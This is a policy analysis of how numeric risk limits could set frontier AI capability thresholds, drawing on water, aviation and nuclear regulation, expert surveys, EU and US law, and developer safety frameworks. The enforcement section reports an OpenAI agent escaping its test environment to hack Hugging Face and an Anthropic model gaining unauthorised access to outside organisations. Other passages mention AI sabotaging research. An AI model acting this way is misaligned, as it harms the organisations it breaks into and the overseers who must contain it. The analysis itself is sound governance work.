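The World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines contain the simplest derivation of all. They suggest that germs in drinking water should cost each person no more than a millionth of a year of healthy life per year. The third edition (2004) works through an example for *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, in a river with 10 parasites per litre:

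1. A case of illness costs 0.0015 healthy years on average, so each person may have about 0.00064 cases a year.
2. About 70% of infections cause illness, which allows roughly 0.0009 infections a year, or 2.5 in a million per day.
3. Each parasite swallowed has a 0.4% chance of causing infection. Someone who drinks a litre a day may therefore swallow about 0.00063 parasites a day.
4. Treatment must reduce 10 parasites per litre to 0.00063, so it may let through about 1 in 16,000.

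The water company then needs filters and disinfection that achieve this removal, and it monitors whether the equipment is working properly. It doesn't have to count infections among its customers.

The example answers the three questions unusually clearly. If the health target were ten times looser, treatment could let through ten times as many parasites. By the fourth edition (2011), the estimated chance of infection per parasite had risen from 0.4% to 20%. The health target stayed the same, so the share of parasites that treatment could let through fell to about 1 in 770,000. Readers can check both results with simple arithmetic.

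The guidelines are only advice, and countries can choose a looser target. Since 2006, US rules have required utilities to test their source water for *Cryptosporidium*, and those with higher levels must remove more of it. A treatment plant can therefore face a stricter requirement if levels in its river rise, just as an AI capability threshold should fall when more attackers appear.

### Aircraft software

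Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight hour, but this limit does not set the rules for software. Engineers can use test and service records to estimate how often a pump or sensor breaks, but a software error is a design flaw that may stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs triggers it. Testing alone could not show that a program meets the limit, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

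DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for software, bases its requirements on the severity of a failure rather than on a numeric safety target. If a software failure could contribute to a catastrophe, the software is Level A and its developers must meet 71 objectives for planning, reviewing and testing it. If the worst result would be minor, the software is Level D, with 26 objectives. The standard warns against treating a level as a failure rate.

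By the first of the three questions, the risk number has no effect here. If regulators changed the limit to one in 100 million, aircraft makers might need fewer backup pumps, but software that could cause a crash would still be Level A. New estimates of how often programs fail would not change the level either, although a new judgement of how severe a failure would be could change it. An outsider can check why a program is Level A but cannot find a calculation showing that Level A is enough.

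Google DeepMind's capability thresholds also depend on severity alone. Aviation's safety record suggests that this approach can work without a risk calculation, provided people judge severity correctly. Boeing rated the unintended activation of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, but such activations contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Aviation's method also relies on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the abilities an AI model picks up in training.

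### What made the links work

The industries that successfully derived operating rules from numeric safety targets used data on parts of the problem and didn't need a long record of the disaster itself. The NRC had no series of ruptured reactor vessels to count, but it had evidence such as samples of irradiated steel and measurements of flaws in vessels from cancelled plants. Water scientists had parasite counts and infection studies, and building committees had records of wind and snow. For frontier AI, there are plenty of test scores and a few trials with volunteers, but little evidence on how many people would attempt an attack or how they would use a model.

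More data will only partly close this gap, because attackers, unlike physical equipment, adapt. The NRC's 2015 analysis of filters excluded sabotage and terrorism. The AI risk estimates published so far are mostly about deliberate misuse, so they have to include the kind of event the NRC left out.

Second, these industries had an agreed model for estimating risk. Building committees use one definition of reliability, and the NRC decided in 1986 that analysts should compare mean estimates with its objectives. Such conventions stop each company from choosing the calculation that suits it, although they do not make a model correct. AI developers have no common model, and published estimates for the same scenario can differ more than tenfold. Even without better data, developers could now agree on some conventions, such as which baseline to use and whether to compare the mean or the median with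 the limit.

A fixed revision schedule seems to matter less. Building standards have one, but the NRC took 25 years to offer an alternative to its reactor vessel limits, and the text of its safety goals has not changed since 1986. These intervals would be far too long for AI. AI developers revise their safety frameworks often, but they have no fixed risk limit to revise them against.

In each of these industries, someone other than the individual company also sets the number or approves the method. A builder cannot lower the reliability target for one difficult project. AI developers mostly choose their own capability thresholds and tests, and would also choose the risk number if they had one. The NRC has recently moved towards an intermediate arrangement. Under its new reactor licensing rules, applicants propose their own risk measures and performance objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating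 Nuclear*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the measures must be acceptable to the NRC. A company that proposes a convenient number therefore still has to persuade the regulator, which can refuse it a licence.

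## Who should set the risk number, and has any regulator done so?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set numeric safety goals for nuclear power, but no regulator has set a numeric risk threshold for frontier AI. The European Union, in its code of practice, asks developers to justify that their risks are acceptable, and California has set numeric criteria for what counts as a catastrophe, but neither has set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

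### Regulators or companies

When a company releases a model, it collects the revenue, while people who never use the model bear part of the risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators therefore have better incentives than companies to choose a limit that suits society, and that they also have more legitimacy. Regulators can also consult the people at risk, as the US nuclear regulator did about its safety goals.

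Applying a risk limit takes knowledge from both governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points, and companies, which know more about their models and customers. But this knowledge matters more for estimating risk than for deciding how much risk to accept. Some experts made this distinction at a November 2024 meeting summarised by the OECD (2025), where they considered the tolerable level of risk a normative question and the actual level an empirical one. On this view, a government could choose the limit without being expert in AI and leave the estimates to people who are.

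A regulator would still have to check companies' risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators may need to produce their own estimates because companies benefit from low ones. As a partial remedy, they suggest that a regulator could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They also suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it, which makes it harder for any one assessor to manipulate the overall estimate.

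The main argument for companies acting first is that society will take years to agree on a limit, and companies are releasing models in the meantime. Choosing a limit means deciding how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. A company that experiments with a risk number gives regulators something to examine. But regulators in other industries have mostly copied existing limits, so a lenient number from the first company to publish one could become everybody's starting point.

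### What experts wanted in 2024

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by researchers at the OECD, GovAI and Oxford, asked experts who should set thresholds. The researchers invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2 and could skip any of them. The statements below concerned thresholds of every kind, including capability thresholds.

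| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Leaving the decision to AI companies alone was the least popular of the survey's 98 statements. The experts also rejected letting companies decide for now and governments later, although this resembles GovAI's own recommendation. They may have objected to the word "solely" in the statement, whereas GovAI wants regulators to start work on the subject at the same time. But they were clearly worried about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (1.54, the second-highest score).

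Participants wanted input from academics (1.43) more than from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but a weaker reason not to ask how much of that risk they would accept.

Participants gave lukewarm support to making thresholds quantitative, at least as ranges. The average rating was 0.62, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share for any statement. One respondent to a parallel public consultation complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". This fits the experts' weak support for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

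These averages are only a rough guide. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have understood some statements differently, including the one about deriving capability thresholds. They also didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have made thresholds seem more popular than they are. About 61% of participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France, although the risks are global.

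### Three ways to choose a level

Whoever sets the number needs a method for choosing it. Koessler and colleagues found three main methods in other industries.

The first is to look at revealed preferences, meaning the risks people already accept. A regulator can study everyday activities such as driving, or industries with similar benefits, as US regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. The surveyed experts were neutral about using everyday activities as a benchmark for AI risk (−0.02). Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, but someone killed by an engineered virus may never have used the AI model that helped make it.

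The second method is to copy limits from other industries or countries. Most regulators appear to have done this, which may be why so many of them limit each individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. That figure would be a poor guide for a technology that affects everyone. Applied to about 8 billion people, it would allow an average of 8,000 deaths a year. It would also allow a one-in-a-million chance each year that AI kills everyone, because each person's risk would still be one in a million. Many regulators therefore have a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

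The third method is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have carried out systematically. Maritime regulators are the main exception. They used airlines' revenues to measure aviation's benefit to society per death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record.

Suppose, for example, that aviation causes one death for every $2 billion of revenue. (The real ratio may be quite different.) At the same ratio, a shipping sector that earns $10 billion a year would be allowed five deaths a year. An AI company that earns $50 billion would be allowed 25, and doubling its revenue would double that allowance. Revenue also leaves out many of AI's potential benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries that nobody pays for directly. Koessler and colleagues nonetheless think that cost-benefit analysis may be necessary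 for AI, because other industries may not offer comparable benefits.

Such an analysis has to settle how much the cost of safeguards should count. A regulator can set a looser limit if safeguards are expensive, but many set two limits instead. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, and risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This principle, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), comes from a British law of 1974. Critics consider it vague and say it stifles innovation. The surveyed experts liked each part of this arrangement for AI, with averages of 0.90 or more, but were neutral on whether there should be exactly two risk thresholds (0.02). They may have wanted more than two, because they also favoured separate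 limits for different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

The regulator must also decide which mistake is worse, blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. If the harm would be huge or irreversible, the second mistake is worse, so the limit should include a larger margin of safety. Dutch nuclear regulators build a similar caution into a formula:

yearly limit for an accident with 10 × N deaths = 1 in (100,000 × N²)

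The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely.

The experts gave similar ratings to three ways of setting risk thresholds for AI: asking experts what they consider acceptable (0.63), copying other industries (0.61), and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). But they agreed that other industries' limits might not apply to AI (0.82).

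### How far existing limits differ

A regulator that wanted to copy an existing limit would have to choose among very different ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a review by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, which found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

| Limit for 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
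|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The strictest acceptable level is 100,000 times lower than the most lenient one. Some of the gap may come from what each limit covers. A limit for a single tunnel should be stricter than one for all the tunnels in a country, just as a limit for one AI model should be stricter than one for the whole industry. But part of the gap probably reflects differences in how much risk regulators will accept.

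The choice would greatly affect a capability threshold. In the invented cyber example, each rise of 10 percentage points in a model's test score multiplied the risk by about 2.5. At that rate, making the limit 100,000 times stricter would lower the capability threshold by more than 120 percentage points, which is more than the test's entire range of 0 to 100%. The imagined developer's limit for biological attacks, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of at least 1,000 deaths, is the same as the UK's "unacceptable" line. It is ten million times higher than the Swiss standard for acceptable risk allows.

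Borrowed limits might also rule out models that people already use. AI now matches a top team of virologists, and the median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues estimated that AI with this ability adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That increase is 120 times the UK's "unacceptable" limit, and the epidemic would be at least a hundred times deadlier than the event that limit covers.

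The comparison overstates the gap between the forecast and the limit, because the forecast covers the whole world. If the UK limit applied to the whole country, which has a little under 1% of the world's population, an equivalent limit for the world would be about 1.2%. The forecast increase would then be roughly at the limit for 1,000 deaths, though still far above any sensible limit for 100,000. The forecasts are also unreliable. Even so, a regulator that copied one of these limits and believed the experts' median estimates would have to demand very strong safeguards or take models off the market. That may be one reason governments have preferred qualitative limits to numeric ones.

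### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. Providers can show that they meet these duties by using a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted over nine months with several rounds of comments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, describes its changes in the introduction mainly as streamlining, clarification and simplification. The final version followed on 10 July 2025.

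The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. A provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a two-tier scheme but lets companies decide what the upper tier contains. Under Measure 4.1, a company defines "systemic risk tiers" for each risk it has identified. These must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, and may also include risk estimates or the model's propensities (how it tends to behave). At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that there is always a next threshold to watch for. For some less central risks, the company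 may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The company must then justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must also include a safety margin for factors such as weak tests, later capability gains and safeguards that attackers get around. The chapter never defines "acceptable" with a number.

Measure 3.4 does require companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words. The chapter's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a combination of "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros, with an X in place of every figure. Companies must therefore estimate risk in their analysis but don't have to include those estimates in their tiers. The Oxford memo by Caputo and colleagues recommends almost the opposite for tiers, with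 numbers first and capabilities as a last resort.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards, assess the risks again and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This decision rule is strict, but the company itself decides what counts as acceptable. The surveyed experts were neutral on strict decision rules of this kind.

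The imagined developer could satisfy these measures without its limit of 1 in 10,000. It could define a tier as the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, rate an attack as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and argue that its classifiers make the risk acceptable. If it did have a numeric limit and made it a hundred times looser, it might not need to change the tier definition, the ratings or the argument.

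The requirement to judge the overall risk is harder to meet with words alone. A company can add a 0.1% chance of one disaster to a 0.2% chance of another. It can't add an "unlikely" biological attack to a "moderate" cyber risk without deciding what the words mean. An AI Office that took this requirement seriously could therefore push companies towards numbers even though the chapter never demands them. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.)

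Measure 1.3 requires a company to assess at least every 12 months whether its safety framework is still adequate, and sooner if it has reason to think it isn't. The reasons can include a serious incident, a near miss or a safeguard that has become less effective, so a change in the outside world can force a review even if the model stays the same. The company must record how and why it changed the framework, but it can conclude from a review that its capability thresholds need no change. Without a fixed limit on risk, the measure doesn't show how far a company should move those thresholds in response to a new estimate.

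The AI Office should be able to retrace a company's reasoning more easily than the public can. It receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its completion, and a report on each model that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. Officials could compare what companies consider acceptable risk, which few others can do, and might eventually use this information to set a common limit.

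This would take more staff. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They also recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years. Such a review would be an obvious time to add a number.

### Enforcement since August 2026

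The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

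Incidents involving AI agents then made enforcement more urgent. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said that providers should get their models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly over specific incidents.

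In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

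Virkkunen said that the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. That list, which may be incomplete, does not include how the companies decide which risks are acceptable. Both companies have signed the code, and Measure 1.3 can require them to reassess their frameworks on grounds that include a serious incident. The AI Office could therefore directly test the link between the two tiers by asking whether the incidents changed the companies' risk estimates and, if so, why their capability thresholds did or did not move.

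### American laws and standards

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, gives numbers for the severity of a catastrophic risk but describes its probability only in words. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model gave expert-level help to create.

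SB 53 also deals with the lower tier by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to show that these thresholds keep the probability of a catastrophe below any level. Its severity figures could still have some effect on where developers set the thresholds. If a developer bases them on which capabilities could cause a catastrophe, as Google DeepMind does with severe harm, a definition of catastrophe that started at 5,000 deaths would probably lead to higher thresholds than one that starts at 50.

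The cyber analysis by Anterola and colleagues uses the statute's $1 billion figure as its reference point, which is the closest any proposal so far has come to a specific risk limit. This use may go beyond what the statute's drafters intended. The statute defines a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage only to establish which disasters it covers, and this does not imply that $900 million in damage is acceptable.

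New York's legislature came closer to an upper tier. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts often decide what is unreasonable, and they can weigh the size of a risk against the cost of preventing it. But a developer could not use that phrase to calculate a capability threshold in advance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

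Voluntary guidance has been no more specific. The US standards agency NIST recommended in 2023 that organisations define their "risk tolerances" for AI, but Koessler and colleagues found that it gave little help on how. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described governments' thresholds as "vague or high-level". They argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one, but do not propose a definitive figure.

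The next opportunity in the United States is a set of minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. It is not yet known whether the standards will mention risk or capability thresholds. Either way, auditors could check whether a company complies with its own capability thresholds, but they would need a stated risk limit to judge whether those thresholds are strict enough.

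## Have AI developers set capability thresholds from a risk number?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety framework sets a maximum probability of a disaster, although no law stops a developer from adopting its own. Both frameworks describe the harms behind their capability thresholds, and OpenAI's also puts numbers on how bad those harms would be. Without a maximum probability, nobody can calculate where the thresholds should be.

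### What the frameworks contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems that could secretly sabotage important work, such as the training of later models, and the last covers AI that automates research.

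Anthropic states severity most clearly in its threshold for novel weapons, which covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic says such a team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates, and the world might have a few hundred such experts. These details help an evaluator design a test, but they don't indicate how likely an attack would become once a model passed it.

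Anthropic does refer to probability when it recommends safeguards for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Two reviewers could agree that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack by a fifth and still disagree about whether that is significant. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge their arguments.

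Earlier versions referred to an upper tier more directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a promise to keep risks below unspecified "acceptable levels". The 2026 rewrite dropped this promise because the total risk also depends on other developers. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to use regardless of what its competitors do, and recommends stricter industry-wide standards that it cannot commit to following alone.

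Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework has two levels of capability threshold. "High" capabilities significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" ones create a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger. For each threshold, the framework describes what the model can do, what harm could follow and which safeguards OpenAI requires.

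Those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Staff must report the residual risk to the group, but the company sets no maximum acceptable level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, criticises the safeguards sections for generally omitting the level of assurance required, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

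OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September it was still applying its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind and Meta also base their thresholds on harm without setting a maximum probability. Developers often revise these documents, so the table gives each one's version.

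| Developer and version | Severity of harm | Maximum probability | Basis for the capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In words; for novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | None | A description of each threat, with no risk calculation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | A threat model for each category, with no risk calculation |
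| Google DeepMind, as quoted by METR in 2025 | "Severe harm" | None | The minimal set of capabilities needed to cause severe harm |
| Meta, 2025 | A list of intolerable outcomes | None | Whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to one of them |

### Why a severity figure is not a risk threshold

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a number, but it sets only how large a harm must be to count, not how likely it may be. For example, if three models had yearly chances of 1 in 50, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million of helping someone kill several thousand people, all three would pose a risk of severe harm in OpenAI's sense, although the first would be 200,000 times as likely as the third to contribute to such harm. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per model per year would rule out only the first.

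OpenAI's thresholds refer to increases in risk, but its framework doesn't specify whether a "significant" increase is relative or absolute, which matters a lot when baseline risks differ.

The severity figure still affects the lower tier, because it helps to decide which dangers get capability thresholds at all. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm.
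- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe as defined.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count as a catastrophe under California's law, which starts at $1 billion, but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition. If OpenAI adopted California's figure, it might have to track more dangers or lower its cyber thresholds. But developers cannot work out from a severity figure how much capability is too much for a given harm.

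OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research, but neither derives its threshold from an estimate of how the chance of disaster rises with the pace of research. Both worry that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer keep up with the risks. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, though the two companies measure progress differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. If its threshold were reached, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic would carry out planned security and monitoring measures. Without an estimate linking the pace of research to risk,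 an outsider cannot tell whether a twofold or fivefold speedup is the better threshold.

### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

The outcome-based thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum suggested come from Meta's 2025 framework. They depend on whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to an intolerable outcome. OpenAI says its five criteria were partly inspired by Meta's framework, and one of them, that a harm be new, is close to Meta's idea of unique enablement.

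Meta tests whether a model uniquely enables a threat scenario, rather than measuring how much the model increases a risk. Suppose a skilled criminal group that tries to shut down a regional power grid has a 2% chance of success, and a model raises this to 40%. The model makes the attack twenty times as likely to succeed, but doesn't uniquely enable it, because the group could already have succeeded without the model. Now suppose another model makes a completely new attack possible, but only with equipment that just three laboratories own. That model does uniquely enable a scenario, even if the chance that anyone carries it out is one in a billion.

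A company could avoid the first problem by defining the scenario more narrowly, for example as an attack by people with no hacking experience. If such people had no chance of succeeding before, a model that gave them a chance would cross the threshold. But the company then has to decide which attackers to include, based on how many there are and how likely they are to try. It has to make much the same judgements as in a risk estimate, without writing them down as numbers.

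The approach also makes it harder to decide how to adjust a threshold when the world changes. If the number of criminal groups doubled, the risk from a model that helps them would roughly double, but whether the model uniquely enables their attack would not change. Meta could respond by adding scenarios or demanding stronger safeguards, but it could not use its outcome-based test to determine how large the response should be.

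### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI researchers in December 2025, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, SaferAI's term for a risk threshold. The researchers found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. That condition could have been a number or a description in words.

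A developer also has to link its risk tolerance to indicators of capability and of how well its safeguards work. SaferAI assessed both tasks under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored only 39% there, compared with 75% on governance. Companies can therefore improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but they have few examples to copy for deriving a threshold from a risk limit. SaferAI suggests that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that people are still developing.

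SaferAI based its criteria on the risk management framework it had published earlier that year, and Campos, Papadatos and Murray of SaferAI all worked on the assessment. A company that avoids risk numbers because it considers the estimates unreliable would lose marks, so the low scores on risk tolerance partly reflect a disagreement about method. But a company that accepts only "acceptable" risk without defining the word has left out something important under almost any method.

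The study is also limited because it covers what companies wrote rather than what they did, it mostly checks whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and its scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for every score so that others can check the results. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that the frameworks may be more useful to companies as internal tools than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account.

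The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. SaferAI argues that a stated risk tolerance would make this easier to see. If a company raised its capability threshold but kept the same risk tolerance, it would have to explain which estimate had changed. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders have to judge each revision by the reasons the company chooses to give.

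### Why companies moved their thresholds

Anthropic records its reasons for changing thresholds in a changelog. Its first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that only prompts further tests and preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer believed these abilities would require the stronger safeguards at the level it first considered. The company had evidently lowered its view of the risk, but the changelog contains no estimate of that risk from before or after the change.

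The same revision removed a numeric safety margin, a sixfold buffer meant to ensure that tests would give a warning well before further scaling took a model past a threshold. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. A developer that can't yet say how far a model is from a capability threshold will find it even harder to say how much risk the threshold allows.

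Anthropic came closer to using a risk model in May 2025, when it loosened a security standard, rather than a threshold, so that the standard no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. For biological weapons, Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. For automated AI research, it considered the main danger to be sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft. It also argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. Each of these steps could go into a calculation, but Anthropic gave no numbers, so readers can't check how much extra risk it accepted.

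The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and rewrote it in February 2026. The February wording referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The two can be very different, since doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

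A further revision in July addressed the case where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve as much each year as if developers had scaled up their training ninefold. By Anthropic's definition, doubling that pace would mean two years of such progress in one, equivalent to scaling up training 81-fold. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

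That decision fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It also means that AI could do a large part of the research without triggering the measures tied to the threshold, and the risk of sabotage by AI might depend more on AI's share of the work than on the overall pace. Anthropic has a separate threshold that covers sabotage. But it justified the revision by what the threshold is supposed to detect, and gave no estimate of how much risk either definition would allow.

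In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. The first version had set a Critical threshold for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It continued to restrict political manipulation through other policies. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected the argument and thought that persuasion should at least have remained a subject of research.

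Here a severity number did help decide what the lower tier contained, but the definition alone can't settle the dispute. A model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything might well contribute to thousands of deaths, for instance by inciting violence. Whether it deserves a threshold depends on how likely that is, and OpenAI gave no estimate. In May 2026, the company published a separate governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, which covers a related danger, "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026).

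OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the dangers it tracks to those it researches, for different reasons. The death toll from a nuclear weapon could easily meet its definition of severe harm. But much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company could not fully study the danger, and building a weapon involves large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. The barriers suggest that the probability of harm is low, but the secrecy only makes that probability harder to estimate, which would call for a wider safety margin under a numeric limit. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each reason.

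None of these public explanations includes a numeric risk estimate. The companies did reason about risk, sometimes sensibly, but an outsider cannot tell whether a revised threshold allows more risk than the old one.

### When models reached the thresholds

The thresholds have nonetheless affected how OpenAI released a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI slowed the release, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it made Astra the first model designated Critical. It said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding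 each step.

That explanation is only about capability, and it was enough to delay a major product. A company can therefore bind itself with a capability threshold that isn't based on a risk number. The lack of a risk number matters more when the company has to decide how strong its safeguards should be. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. With a limit on risk and an estimate of what the monitoring prevents, OpenAI could work out whether a system that used less computing would be enough or one that used more was necessary. Without them, it has to rely on its advisory group's view of what is sufficient.

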